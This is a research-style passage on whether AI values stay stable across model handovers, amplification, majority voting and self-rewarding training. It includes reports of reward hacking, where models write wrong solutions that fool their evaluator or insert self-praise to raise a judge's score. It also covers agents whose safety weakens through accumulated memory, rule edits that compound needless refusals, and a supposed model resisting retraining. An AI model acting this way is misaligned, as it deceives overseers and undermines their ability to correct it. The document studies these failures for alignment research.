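Another approach is to let capability rise only as fast as oversight does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. In the model, this amounts to holding the ratio of h to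 r above a chosen level. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in the measure. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems and also shapes their values.

AI itself may be the largest source of extra oversight. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. In April 2026, Anthropic also had Claude agents study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined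 work. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

An AI reviewer from the same line may share the deviation it is supposed to correct. Its oversight would then be most useful when the line is close to the intended values and would weaken sooner as the line moves away. Suppose that AI assistance doubles h from 0.2 to 0.4, but halves the distance at which oversight loses half its strength, from 1 to 0.5. The recovery factor improves from 0.9 to 0.7, but the basin shrinks from 1 to 0.87. A developer who tracked only the speed of recovery would see an improvement, even though a deviation of 0.9, which the old arrangement would have corrected, would now grow.

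## Iterated amplification and distillation as a fixed-point iteration

An older proposal tries to make AI-assisted oversight grow along with the models it checks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, considered tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge alone, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Their method alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the answers that this team produces. If A(X) is the team made up of the person and copies of model X, and D is the training, then

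X(n+1) = D(A(X(n)))

Each round of amplification and distillation is a handover from one model to the next. In the 2018 experiments, the rounds ran together in one continuous training process, but the same map applies if each round produces a separate generation.

### One round on a concrete question

Christiano and his co-authors use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks one copy of the model to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs, and a third to look for risks. Suppose the copies report that design A would carry 10% more passengers than design B but cost 15% more and close a main road for a year. The person weighs these reports and chooses B. The question and the answer "B" then become a training example.

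From many such examples, the next model learns to answer in one step questions that previously took a person and three copies of the previous model. It can then help with a larger question, such as what the city should build over the next twenty years. At the beginning, the model answers at random, so the person answers the questions that are easy enough to answer alone, and the model learns those first.

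The method resembles the training of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which also learn to imitate a stronger, slower version of themselves. A game's rules determine who won, but this method has no outside score. It depends on the person for its goal, which is implicit in how they split up questions and weigh the answers. The team can be inefficient, but it has to do better than one copy alone, or the next model would have nothing to learn from it.

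### HCH, the intended fixed point

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first published in 2016, describes where the rounds of amplification and distillation should lead. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgement, though it had plenty of problems.

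To write HCH as a fixed point, let T be a table with an answer to every question up to some length. Let F(T) be the table of answers Hugh would give if he could look up answers in T. HCH is a table for which F(T) = T. If distillation copies perfectly, each round of training applies F once.

A question has depth 1 if Hugh answers it without the machine, and depth d if he consults the machine only on questions of lower depth, whatever answers it gives. After one round, the model gives Hugh's own answer to every question of depth 1. After two rounds, it also answers questions of depth 2 correctly, because Hugh worked from correct sub-answers. After d rounds, the model's answer to a question of depth d is final, even if the first model was random.

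If every question has a finite depth, Banach's theorem applies to this iteration. Let the distance between two tables be 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the lowest depth at which they disagree. Each round at least halves this distance, so k is 1/2 and the fixed point is unique. But two tables that differ on a single question of the lowest depth are the maximum distance apart. Once distillation gets one such question wrong, the bound δ/(1 − k) no longer rules out any table, so the effect of errors needs a separate calculation.

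Circular questions need not have a unique fixed point. If Hugh passes a question on to the machine unchanged, F leaves that entry of the table as it was, so every possible answer is a fixed point. If he always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, no answer is a fixed point, and successive models alternate between yes and no.

### The objection about strange fixed points

In the comments under Christiano's post, the user cousin_it asked what other fixed points there might be. HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its readers into giving the same answer. It could also be irrationally convinced of something, such as that God exists, while holding that nobody can communicate the proof. Any real system would only approximate HCH, and cousin_it asked whether the approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

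Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the chain of questions need not end. He said that if one of these solutions is bad, people have to rule it out themselves and shouldn't count on a method to find the good one by magic.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion could end, since a perfect copy of Hugh would do whatever Hugh does. Vaniver suggested that Hugh answer what he can and divide the rest into parts, as a mathematician divides a proof into lemmas. Hugh could also pass along a record of how the question arose, so that a later copy would notice if the questions were going in a circle. Kennaway concluded that Hugh should only ask questions that are smaller, in some well-defined sense, than the one he was given. This rule also excludes the universal answer as a fixed point, because Hugh answers the smallest questions without reading anything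 from the machine.

Kennaway doubted that much would be gained, since the process would only give the conclusions Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. The speed-up could still be enormous. cousin_it proposed ten levels of people, where each person works for one day and can ask ten questions of the level below. This adds up to 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it wasn't convinced, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether difficult thinking can be divided into short pieces, as the fixed-point argument requires.

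### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks:

- applying a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times in a row and finding where one item ends up;
- working out the value of a variable defined by a chain of assignments;
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding the label attached to a point's part of a network.

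A short program took the person's role. It split the task of applying the shuffle 20 times into applying it 10 times, then 10 times again. A second network learned to imitate this program, so training rarely had to call the program itself. The training problems started small and got larger whenever the model reached 85% accuracy.

The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than with direct training on correct answers, and needed about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split up questions. The low number of calls is the most important result for the proposal because human time is the scarce resource.

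On the shuffle task, the model became accurate on shallow questions before deep ones, as the argument about depth predicts. The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model was one level down, because one answer needs several correct sub-answers. The network task included a circular question. To find the first step on the route from x to y, the program submitted the same question again, compared the reply with an alternative and kept whichever looked closer. The circularity did no harm, presumably because the program could check directly whether two points were connected.

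Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break down messy real questions. Unlike the questions the method is meant for, the tasks also had known answers, which made progress easy to measure.

### What later work has shown

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes amplification. He says the team made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable labels don't benefit from extra reasoning, so splitting them into subtasks doesn't help.

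Results are much better where success can be checked. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when repeated attempts plus an imperfect judge can make a weak model strong. Its theorems separate two requirements, coverage and identifiability. Coverage means that each attempt is good with probability at least α, so k independent attempts include a good one with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Identifiability means that a judge comparing a good attempt with a bad one prefers the good one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. Over r independent votes on a pair, the majority picks the bad attempt with probability at most e^(−2rσ²), so any σ above zero is enough in principle, given enough votes.

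They also proved that coverage can't replace identifiability. Suppose one of M options is bad, the model proposes all of them equally often, and the judge has no information about which is bad. Then the judge can't do better than chance in every case, however many attempts it sees.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the small model GPT-5.4 nano on 500 real software repairs. One attempt succeeded 67.0% of the time. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0% of the tasks, and sixteen attempts raised this only to 79.2%. The judges' choice among the eight succeeded on 76.4%, and 89% of the remaining tasks had no correct attempt to choose. More sampling can't fix these failures if the model has no chance of producing the right answer. The model was never retrained on the selected answers, so this is evidence about amplification without distillation.

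In another test, a judge's σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09 after it gained access to the surrounding code. At 0.09, the formula requires 285 votes to bring the bound for one pair down to 1%, assuming the votes are independent.

### Errors under a majority vote

Splitting a question into parts creates more chances for error. If an answer depends on ten sub-answers that are each wrong 1% of the time, it is wrong almost 10% of the time, and a model trained on such answers starts the next round with that error rate. In 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, which combines several fairly reliable copies of a model into a more reliable group.

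The simplest version is a majority vote among three copies. Let p be the probability that a copy gives a wrong answer, and suppose for now that the copies err independently and that all wrong answers agree. The vote fails if two or three copies are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If distillation then adds an error ε,

p(n+1) = ε + 3p(n)² − 2p(n)³

For ε = 0.05, there is a stable fixed point at about 0.061 and an unstable one at about 0.395. If the first model is wrong less than 39.5% of the time, repeated iteration brings the error to about 6%, slightly more than the 5% that distillation adds by itself. As ε rises, the two points move closer together, and they meet and vanish at ε = 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. The table starts from a perfect model and caps the error at 100%.

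| Round | Error with ε = 0.05 | Error with ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 23.5% |
| 30 | 6.1% | 32.6% |
| 38 | 6.1% | 100% |

With ε = 0.10 the error barely moves between rounds 10 and 20, which could easily pass for convergence.

John von Neumann had used the same idea to show how a computer with unreliable parts could work reliably. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, state that when a three-input majority gate reverses its output with probability ε, voting helps only if ε is below 1/6. This limit is higher than 0.096 because a reversal sometimes turns a wrong yes-or-no answer into a right one. Distillation errors are unlikely to correct wrong answers in this way when a question has many possible answers.

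If each answer depends on ten sub-answers, and three copies vote on each of those, the answer's error rate is about ten times that of each majority vote. The largest tolerable ε then falls from 9.6% to about 0.8%. Christiano argued similarly that splitting a question multiplies the error by a constant and voting at best squares it, so combining the two works if the initial error is small enough.

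Christiano listed complications that the formula leaves out. Good answers to an open question may all differ, so he had the three copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals they approve. If 99 good answers and one bad one are equally likely, and copies with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting can't reduce the error below 1%. The copies must also be about equally able, since a hostile copy that is much cleverer than the others could steer them towards a bad choice that looks fine to them.

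### Whether copies make independent mistakes

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so independence is a poor assumption. To see how much this matters, suppose that in a share c of cases all three copies stand or fall together, and that otherwise they err independently. The share c is then also the correlation between two copies' errors. The rule becomes

p(n+1) = ε + c·p(n) + (1 − c)·(3p(n)² − 2p(n)³)

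and the greatest tolerable ε falls to 0.096·(1 − c).

| Correlation c | Settled error for ε = 0.05 | Greatest tolerable ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 0.26 | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.36 | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | none | 4.8% |
| 1 | none | 0 |

At c = 1 the vote does not reduce the error, which grows by ε every round, just as a deviation does in the straight-line rule with k = 1.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the values 0.26 and 0.36 in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' activations with simple classifiers. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. Errors are probably more correlated between copies of a single model. Mixing families helped little. The rate at which two models both accepted a false claim fell only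 from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

Direct tests of voting among runs of one model support the same conclusion. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, below the 78.5% of a single plain run, because at least two of the three often misread a scene in the same way. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to reduce such shared errors on competition mathematics by giving each copy a different reasoning strategy. No change of prompt moved the score by more than about 2 points, while switching to a better model moved it by 8.

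Voting also makes errors more common on some questions, which an average across questions can hide. If copies are wrong 60% of the time on a question and agree on the same wrong answer, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time. After three rounds without any distillation error, the rate is 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority approaches the share of situations in which most voters are wrong together. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, security amplification, and meant reliability amplification only for failures that occur at random in a copy, whatever the question.

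*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that better reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but concentrates the remaining ones on the same wrong answers, where voting can't help. Likewise, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. If this trend continues, ε would fall and c would rise from one generation to the next, and the line would be safer only if ε fell faster than 1 − c.

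Choosing voters for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on the very hard test Humanity's Last Exam. But the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer on that test, so part of the reduction came from deadlocks replacing wrong answers. That is still useful if a person can look into the deadlocks.

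### Correlated errors in automated alignment research

The same problem affects plans to have each generation of AI assess the safety of the next. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that such a programme could produce a confident but badly wrong assessment even if no model tries to sabotage it. They imagine one generation writing ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose each paper would miss scheming 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss scheming when it is false, the chance is at least 5%.

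Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI researchers because they share weights and training data, and because training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers overlook. They doubt that iterated amplification in its present form would solve this. Some sub-questions would still require difficult judgement, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. The method also has no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Other sciences can correct such mistakes later, but in alignment research, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a misaligned model.

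Leike's post is more hopeful. He argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a model that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do. They will be able to read and understand its work because it is at their own level. Where the model's judgement is weak, it could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication by the same model would catch chance errors but not a false assumption shared by every run. When a commenter raised this point, Leike agreed that it was a worry, and expected that for a time people would still evaluate the important results and could steer the models around shared errors.

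Chen and colleagues at Anthropic respond by automating only work that public benchmarks can score, which leaves less room for flawed human judgement to let errors through. This mostly avoids the argument, since no benchmark measures whether a successor is safe overall.

### Errors of competence and errors of values

In the voting rule, p counts every wrong answer alike, whether a copy miscalculated the cost of a tram line or gave too little weight to the people whose homes the line would demolish. The training doesn't distinguish between these errors either. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn the person's goals and become competent at the same time, from the same examples.

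But copies probably share one kind of error more than the other. An arithmetic slip may occur in one copy and not in the next, whereas a wrong weighting of costs and benefits comes from training that all the copies share. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models stand in for individual voters, where a typical error is misrepresenting what someone wants. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not improve representation for the worst-represented group. In the voting rule, c would be close to 1 for errors of this kind, so even a tiny ε would accumulate.

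A person could miss the growing error in values. Suppose ε is 0.05 for competence, with c = 0, and 0.002 for values, with c = 1. After 20 rounds, the competence error has settled at 6%, while the value error has reached 4% and is still rising. All the copies agree whenever they make the value error, so the person has no disagreement to investigate.

The person's own mistakes set another limit, as in Dai's argument about overseers. Since p measures only the distance from HCH, a line with p = 0 would still reproduce whatever Hugh gets wrong after unlimited consultation with himself. Hugh can reduce the separate risk of being misled by a clever answer if he asks only narrow questions and distrusts persuasive replies. Christiano saw a tradeoff here, since a more guarded person gets a less capable system, and he left open whether a prudent person could avoid it.

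Tests and proofs can expose many errors of competence without relying on anyone's values. To catch errors in how a model weighs benefits against drawbacks, a judge needs some other information about which answer is wrong, and another copy of the same model is unlikely to have it. Someone outside the loop could supply it by answering a random sample of the value questions before seeing the model's replies. If the model gets 4% of these questions wrong, that person would need to answer about 75 of them to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

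## Language models that judge and train themselves

In iterated amplification, a person decides how to split up each question and how to weigh the replies, but a self-rewarding language model has no such person. It writes several answers to a request, scores them itself and trains to prefer the ones it scored highest. The trained model then writes and scores the answers for the next round, so each generation supplies both the training text and its scores. Without outside input, the map from one generation to the next is self-referential.

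### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). Suppose a user asks whether to repay a loan early. The model writes four answers, then uses a grading instruction to score each one out of five, giving perhaps 2, 3, 3 and 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. Each training round uses many such pairs.

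Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, which they had trained on some human-written examples. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another AI picks the better of two answers, three successive models beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons. Their answers also more than doubled in length. AI judges tend to pick longer answers, so some of the gain may come from length rather than quality.

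The loop trains the model to write better answers but does little to make it a better judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Tianhao Wu and colleagues, July 2024) added a step in which the model compares its own gradings and trains on the better ones. After four rounds, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for answer length.

Three or four rounds are too few to show where such a loop ends up. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments, self-rewarding models typically improve a lot in the early rounds and then plateau.

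### What happens in longer runs

A model can keep changing after its quality stops improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes runs in which answers keep getting longer while the share of correct ones stays flat, typically between training steps 100 and 200. This happens even when the model doesn't judge its own answers. The guide recommends changing the training formula so that it doesn't reward each extra word, and capping the length of answers.

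Judges can go wrong in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge to write critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the judge learned to increase its reward by repeating the same critique. Its responses became excessively long, and its critique reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) has the clearest example of a self-judging loop that collapses. The reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes".

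Giving the evaluator the true answers for 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse and, surprisingly, so did giving it 1%. The smaller share was probably enough because a trick for getting a "Yes" works on nearly every prompt, so the model loses reward for using it wherever the evaluator has the true answer. A mistaken belief about one subject would be harder to catch, since true answers about other subjects wouldn't expose it. Stopping early would also have avoided the collapse, but the evaluator would have remained just as easy to fool.

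*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a cruder trick by a model trained to predict what a computer environment will return. A judge model scored the predictions, and the predicting model could raise its score by inserting praise of its own prediction. The developers made part of the reward depend on a fixed rule that praise cannot influence, which checks whether the output is correct.

Judges may also favour their own style even when no one is trying to fool them. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by people and other models, and that training a model to recognise its own text better also made it favour that text more. Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation the same year. They proposed that judges give higher marks than people do to text the judges find predictable, whoever wrote it, and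 a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. In a self-rewarding loop, this preference would make typical answers more common, whether or not they were good.

### A contraction towards confidence

Fu and colleagues proved that a loop of this kind contracts, which seems at first to be what a developer would want to hear. Their loop makes the preference for predictable text the entire reward. If π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, the reward is

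r(y|x) = log π(y|x)

An answer therefore scores well exactly when the model was already likely to give it. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers. Training then moves it towards the higher-reward answer in each pair, with a penalty for moving far from the current model.

The quantity that contracts is the policy condition number κ, which has nothing to do with Kesten's exponent. For each prompt, take the model's most likely answer y* and divide 1 by its probability. The average over prompts is κ:

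κ = E[1/π(y*|x)]

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has κ = 1, and one that chooses among 50 answers with equal probability has κ = 50. Long answers make κ very large. If a model gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

Fu and colleagues showed that after T rounds

κ(T) ≤ U + q^T·(κ(0) − U)

where U is the fixed point and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its own favourite answer on any prompt. For n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11. If κ starts at 50 and U is 2, the bound falls to 6.4 after one round, 2.4 after two and 2.04 after three.

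The proof also assumes that the network can represent the best possible result of each round, that the penalty has a suitable strength, and that the favourite answer always leads the runner-up by a margin γ, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The rate also depends heavily on the length of the answers. For the 100-word answer, c is at most 1/38,000, so q is no better than about 0.66 with 10,000 pairs. For a 1,000-word answer at the same confidence per word, q is indistinguishable from 1. The contraction result therefore applies to short answers, such as the solution to a sum, and is of little use for essays or advice.

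The final guarantee concerns the chance that the last model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is now a chosen tolerance and not the handover error. Up to logarithmic factors, this chance is at most

(1/(γδ√n))·[1/√c + √κ(0)/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The second term in the brackets comes from the first model and shrinks with every round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a bad start, whereas a single round can fail badly when κ(0) is about as large as n. But c covers every model in the run, including the first, so κ(0) cannot exceed 1/c. This means the shrinking term is never larger than the permanent one, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Repeated rounds may still overcome a bad start, but this formula shows little of that recovery.

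### Why confidence is not correctness

Neither κ nor the final guarantee depends on which answer is right. Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers, and gives the wrong one 60% of the time. If training is exact, each round raises the odds between the two answers to some power above 1, and this power is higher when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. With a power of 2, the odds in favour of the wrong answer rise from 1.5 to 2.25 after one round and 5.06 after two.

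| Round | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

If the model had started by giving the right answer 60% of the time, the two middle columns would swap and κ would be the same in every row. The same applies to values. If the answers are flattering or frank instead of wrong or right, a model that starts out flattering slightly more than half the time ends up always flattering.

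The loop has stable fixed points at complete certainty in either answer and an unstable one at 50%. Two models that start by assigning 49% and 51% probability to the same answer are almost identical, but after seven rounds they assign more than 99% to opposite answers. Their κ values have converged even though the models have moved almost as far apart as possible, so a contraction in one summary number is not evidence that the models themselves contract.

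Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds aim only at internal consistency, not at any external preference. They still describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. It does guard against one flaw, hesitancy, but it amplifies any bias that already affects the answer the model is most likely to give.

This also explains how such a loop can produce real gains and then stop. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer on seven questions out of ten and a 40% chance on the other three. Its accuracy starts at 54%. As its confidence grows, its accuracy rises to 70%, because it comes to answer the first seven questions correctly every time. Accuracy can't rise further, since by then it always gives the wrong answer to the other three. A majority vote among many copies of the original model would have reached the same 70%.

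A judge can do better if it has information the writer lacks. Suppose each round squares the odds of the right answer, as before, and the judge's ability to spot mistakes then doubles them. A right answer that starts at 40% rises to 47%, 61%, 83% and 98% over four rounds. The starting probability above which the right answer wins out falls from 50% to 33%, so the loop corrects moderate errors but still entrenches severe ones. Yuan and colleagues' judge, which grades against a written instruction, may well have some of this ability. That is plausible for arithmetic, where checking is often easier than solving, but less so for values, because a model that doesn't treat flattery as a fault when it writes is unlikely to mark it down when it grades.

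An outside reference has a similar effect. If a share w of the training signal always supplies the right answer to this question, a model that starts at 40% recovers once w exceeds about 13%, and a model recovers from any starting point once w exceeds about 17%. Both thresholds are much higher than the 1% that prevented collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, because here the reference has to change an answer the model already tends to give.

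### Measuring drift during self-improvement

A developer could let a model improve itself and stop it when it has moved too far from where it began. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tested such a system with the small model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, split equally among programming problems, questions that invite common misconceptions, and school mathematics. Each task had its own series of up to 20 improvement cycles, so a cycle is closer to revising a prompt or an answer than to training a successor.

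The system's drift score, the Goal Drift Index, combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), the statistical distribution of the output (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). Sahoo and colleagues set these weights by comparing the measurements with people's judgements of drift. A run was supposed to stop if the index passed 0.44, quality stopped changing, the risk of losing earlier gains became too high or an answer broke all its constraints.

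| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles. Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, and more than half of the truthfulness violations were fabrications. Programs and sums have definite tests of success, but Sahoo and colleagues suggest that truthfulness may have fared worse because a more fluent answer to a question of fact can look like an improvement even when it is less true.

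It is less clear whether the runs converged. The paper reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did. Only the second figure matches its count of 173 out of 189. It also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, which is hard to reconcile with runs that stop early.

The drift score has a more important weakness for values. If each component runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their weighted sum, a complete reversal of meaning with nothing else changed would score 0.38, below the limit. Changing "you should tell your doctor" to "you should not tell your doctor" comes close to this case. The score also measures distance from the starting point rather than from v, so it would count correcting a bad starting value as drift.

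### Agents that learn from their own experience

Some AI agents improve without any change to their parameters by storing notes, past solutions and tools for use in later tasks. Shuai Shao and colleagues found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) that accumulating memories can weaken safety training, even in agents built on leading models of the time. Some agents also introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools.

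Pu and colleagues cite later work by Zhao and colleagues in which accumulated experience likewise weakened safety, even though no one intended harm. One plausible mechanism is selection. If an agent stores only the tasks it completed, its memory contains no refusals, so a hazardous request resembles many past cases of doing what the user asked. The judgement that a task succeeded serves as the reward, as the model's own scores do in a self-rewarding loop.

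Quality can also decline unnoticed. In work by Song and colleagues, also cited in the survey, the scores a system used to accept its own revisions rose while an outside measure of correctness fell. If the system can also revise its criteria, a higher score may mean only that the test has become easier. Pu and colleagues therefore want independent assessment over many versions. To test whether a new improvement method is better than the old one, they recommend starting from the same system and continuing it separately with each method, using the same budget.

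Evidence of decline in agents with growing memories can't be used to estimate the slope for handovers between models. Deleting an agent's memory restores the original agent and is much easier than removing a value from a trained network. But an agent's records often become training data, which passes the deviation into its successor's parameters.

### Models that edit their own principles

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment in which AI models could edit the documents that define their principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently, and put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it. Naam calls the outcome surprisingly positive but also warns about loss of control.

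The agreement among models is encouraging because a different result was quite possible. Hao and Ho's models, for instance, nearly always chose to pass on their own preferences, and a model with that tendency might have used the chance to protect itself. However, all these models learned from much the same human writing, and their developers trained them to value honesty, so their agreement is closer to one judgment repeated than to independent confirmation. The models also gave their approval only in writing, and they may act differently under the new rules.

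Some of the edits could also lead away from the intended values. People want a model to protect them from harm, but only up to a point. If each round of stricter rules made a model refuse 1.3 times as many harmless requests, a refusal rate of 2% would exceed 27% after ten rounds. The rule about putting society above the company could also have both good and bad effects. It would help if a company told its model to deceive customers, but a model might also invoke it to resist retraining that it wrongly believed would harm the public. This would weaken the correction that Christiano's basin depends on.

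The direction of an edit matters less than whether repeated edits converge on a sensible result. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. When asked to improve its prompt, GPT-4o settled on a length of 200 to 300 words but kept changing the text, and about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. It kept replacing one framework with another and adding special cases, even when nothing had gone wrong.

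If every word were equally likely to be removed, only 3% of the original words would remain after ten rewrites. This estimate is too low because common words survive. Different wording can express the same principles, just as different reward functions can rank every policy the same way. Counting words therefore can't show whether the prompts' principles are staying the same or shifting slightly with each rewrite.

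Scientific abstracts do settle when models revise them repeatedly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), the changes quickly became small, and the text then fluctuated slightly within what the paper calls a soft fixed-point region. The size of the fluctuations depended on how much randomness the model used in choosing words, much as the stationary spread depends on σ. One difference may be that an abstract has to report the same findings clearly after every revision, while a set of principles has no such fixed content to preserve, so a model told to improve it can always make another change.

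### Designing a test of value stability

None of these experiments shows whether a line of self-judging models would correct a deviation in its values. A direct test would implant a deviation of known size, run the training loop for many rounds, and measure the deviation again with a judge that has no part in the training.

The two-copy method for measuring a slope would suit self-rewarding training. Suppose one copy learns to flatter users in 30 percentage points more of its answers than the other, and both then go through identical self-rewarding rounds. A group of people who see the answers but not the model's marks could serve as the outside judge. They would also notice if both copies moved away from the intended values together.

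One round would be too few to estimate the contraction factor well. With 400 test questions per model, the gap between the copies has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. After one round, a contraction factor of 0.9 would leave a gap of 27 points and a factor of 0.95 would leave 28.5, a difference too small to detect. After ten rounds, the gaps would be 10.5 and 18 points, and the difference would be about twice the standard error.

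The two-answer example shows why the experiment also needs deviations of several sizes. A loop may correct a model that flatters in 40% of its answers but entrench the habit in one that flatters in 60%, so testing only the first could wrongly suggest that the loop corrects both. It would also help to implant the habit in the model's writing alone and in its grading alone, because a model that flatters has a restoring force if it still marks flattery down, but not if it marks flattery up.

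Varying the judge inside the loop would show where any correction comes from:

| Judge used in training | What a shrinking gap would show |
|---|---|
| The current model | The loop corrects the deviation unaided |
| The original model, kept unchanged | A fixed judge is enough, even without people |
| The current model, with human verdicts on 1% or 10% of prompts | How much outside judgement the correction needs |

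Human verdicts should cover the implanted trait in some runs and only other subjects in the rest. Comparing the two would show whether a small set of human verdicts also protects traits it doesn't directly cover. Developers should also record the model's scores for its own work alongside the human verdicts. If the model's scores keep rising while the human ratings start to fall, the loop has begun to reward something other than what the human judges value.

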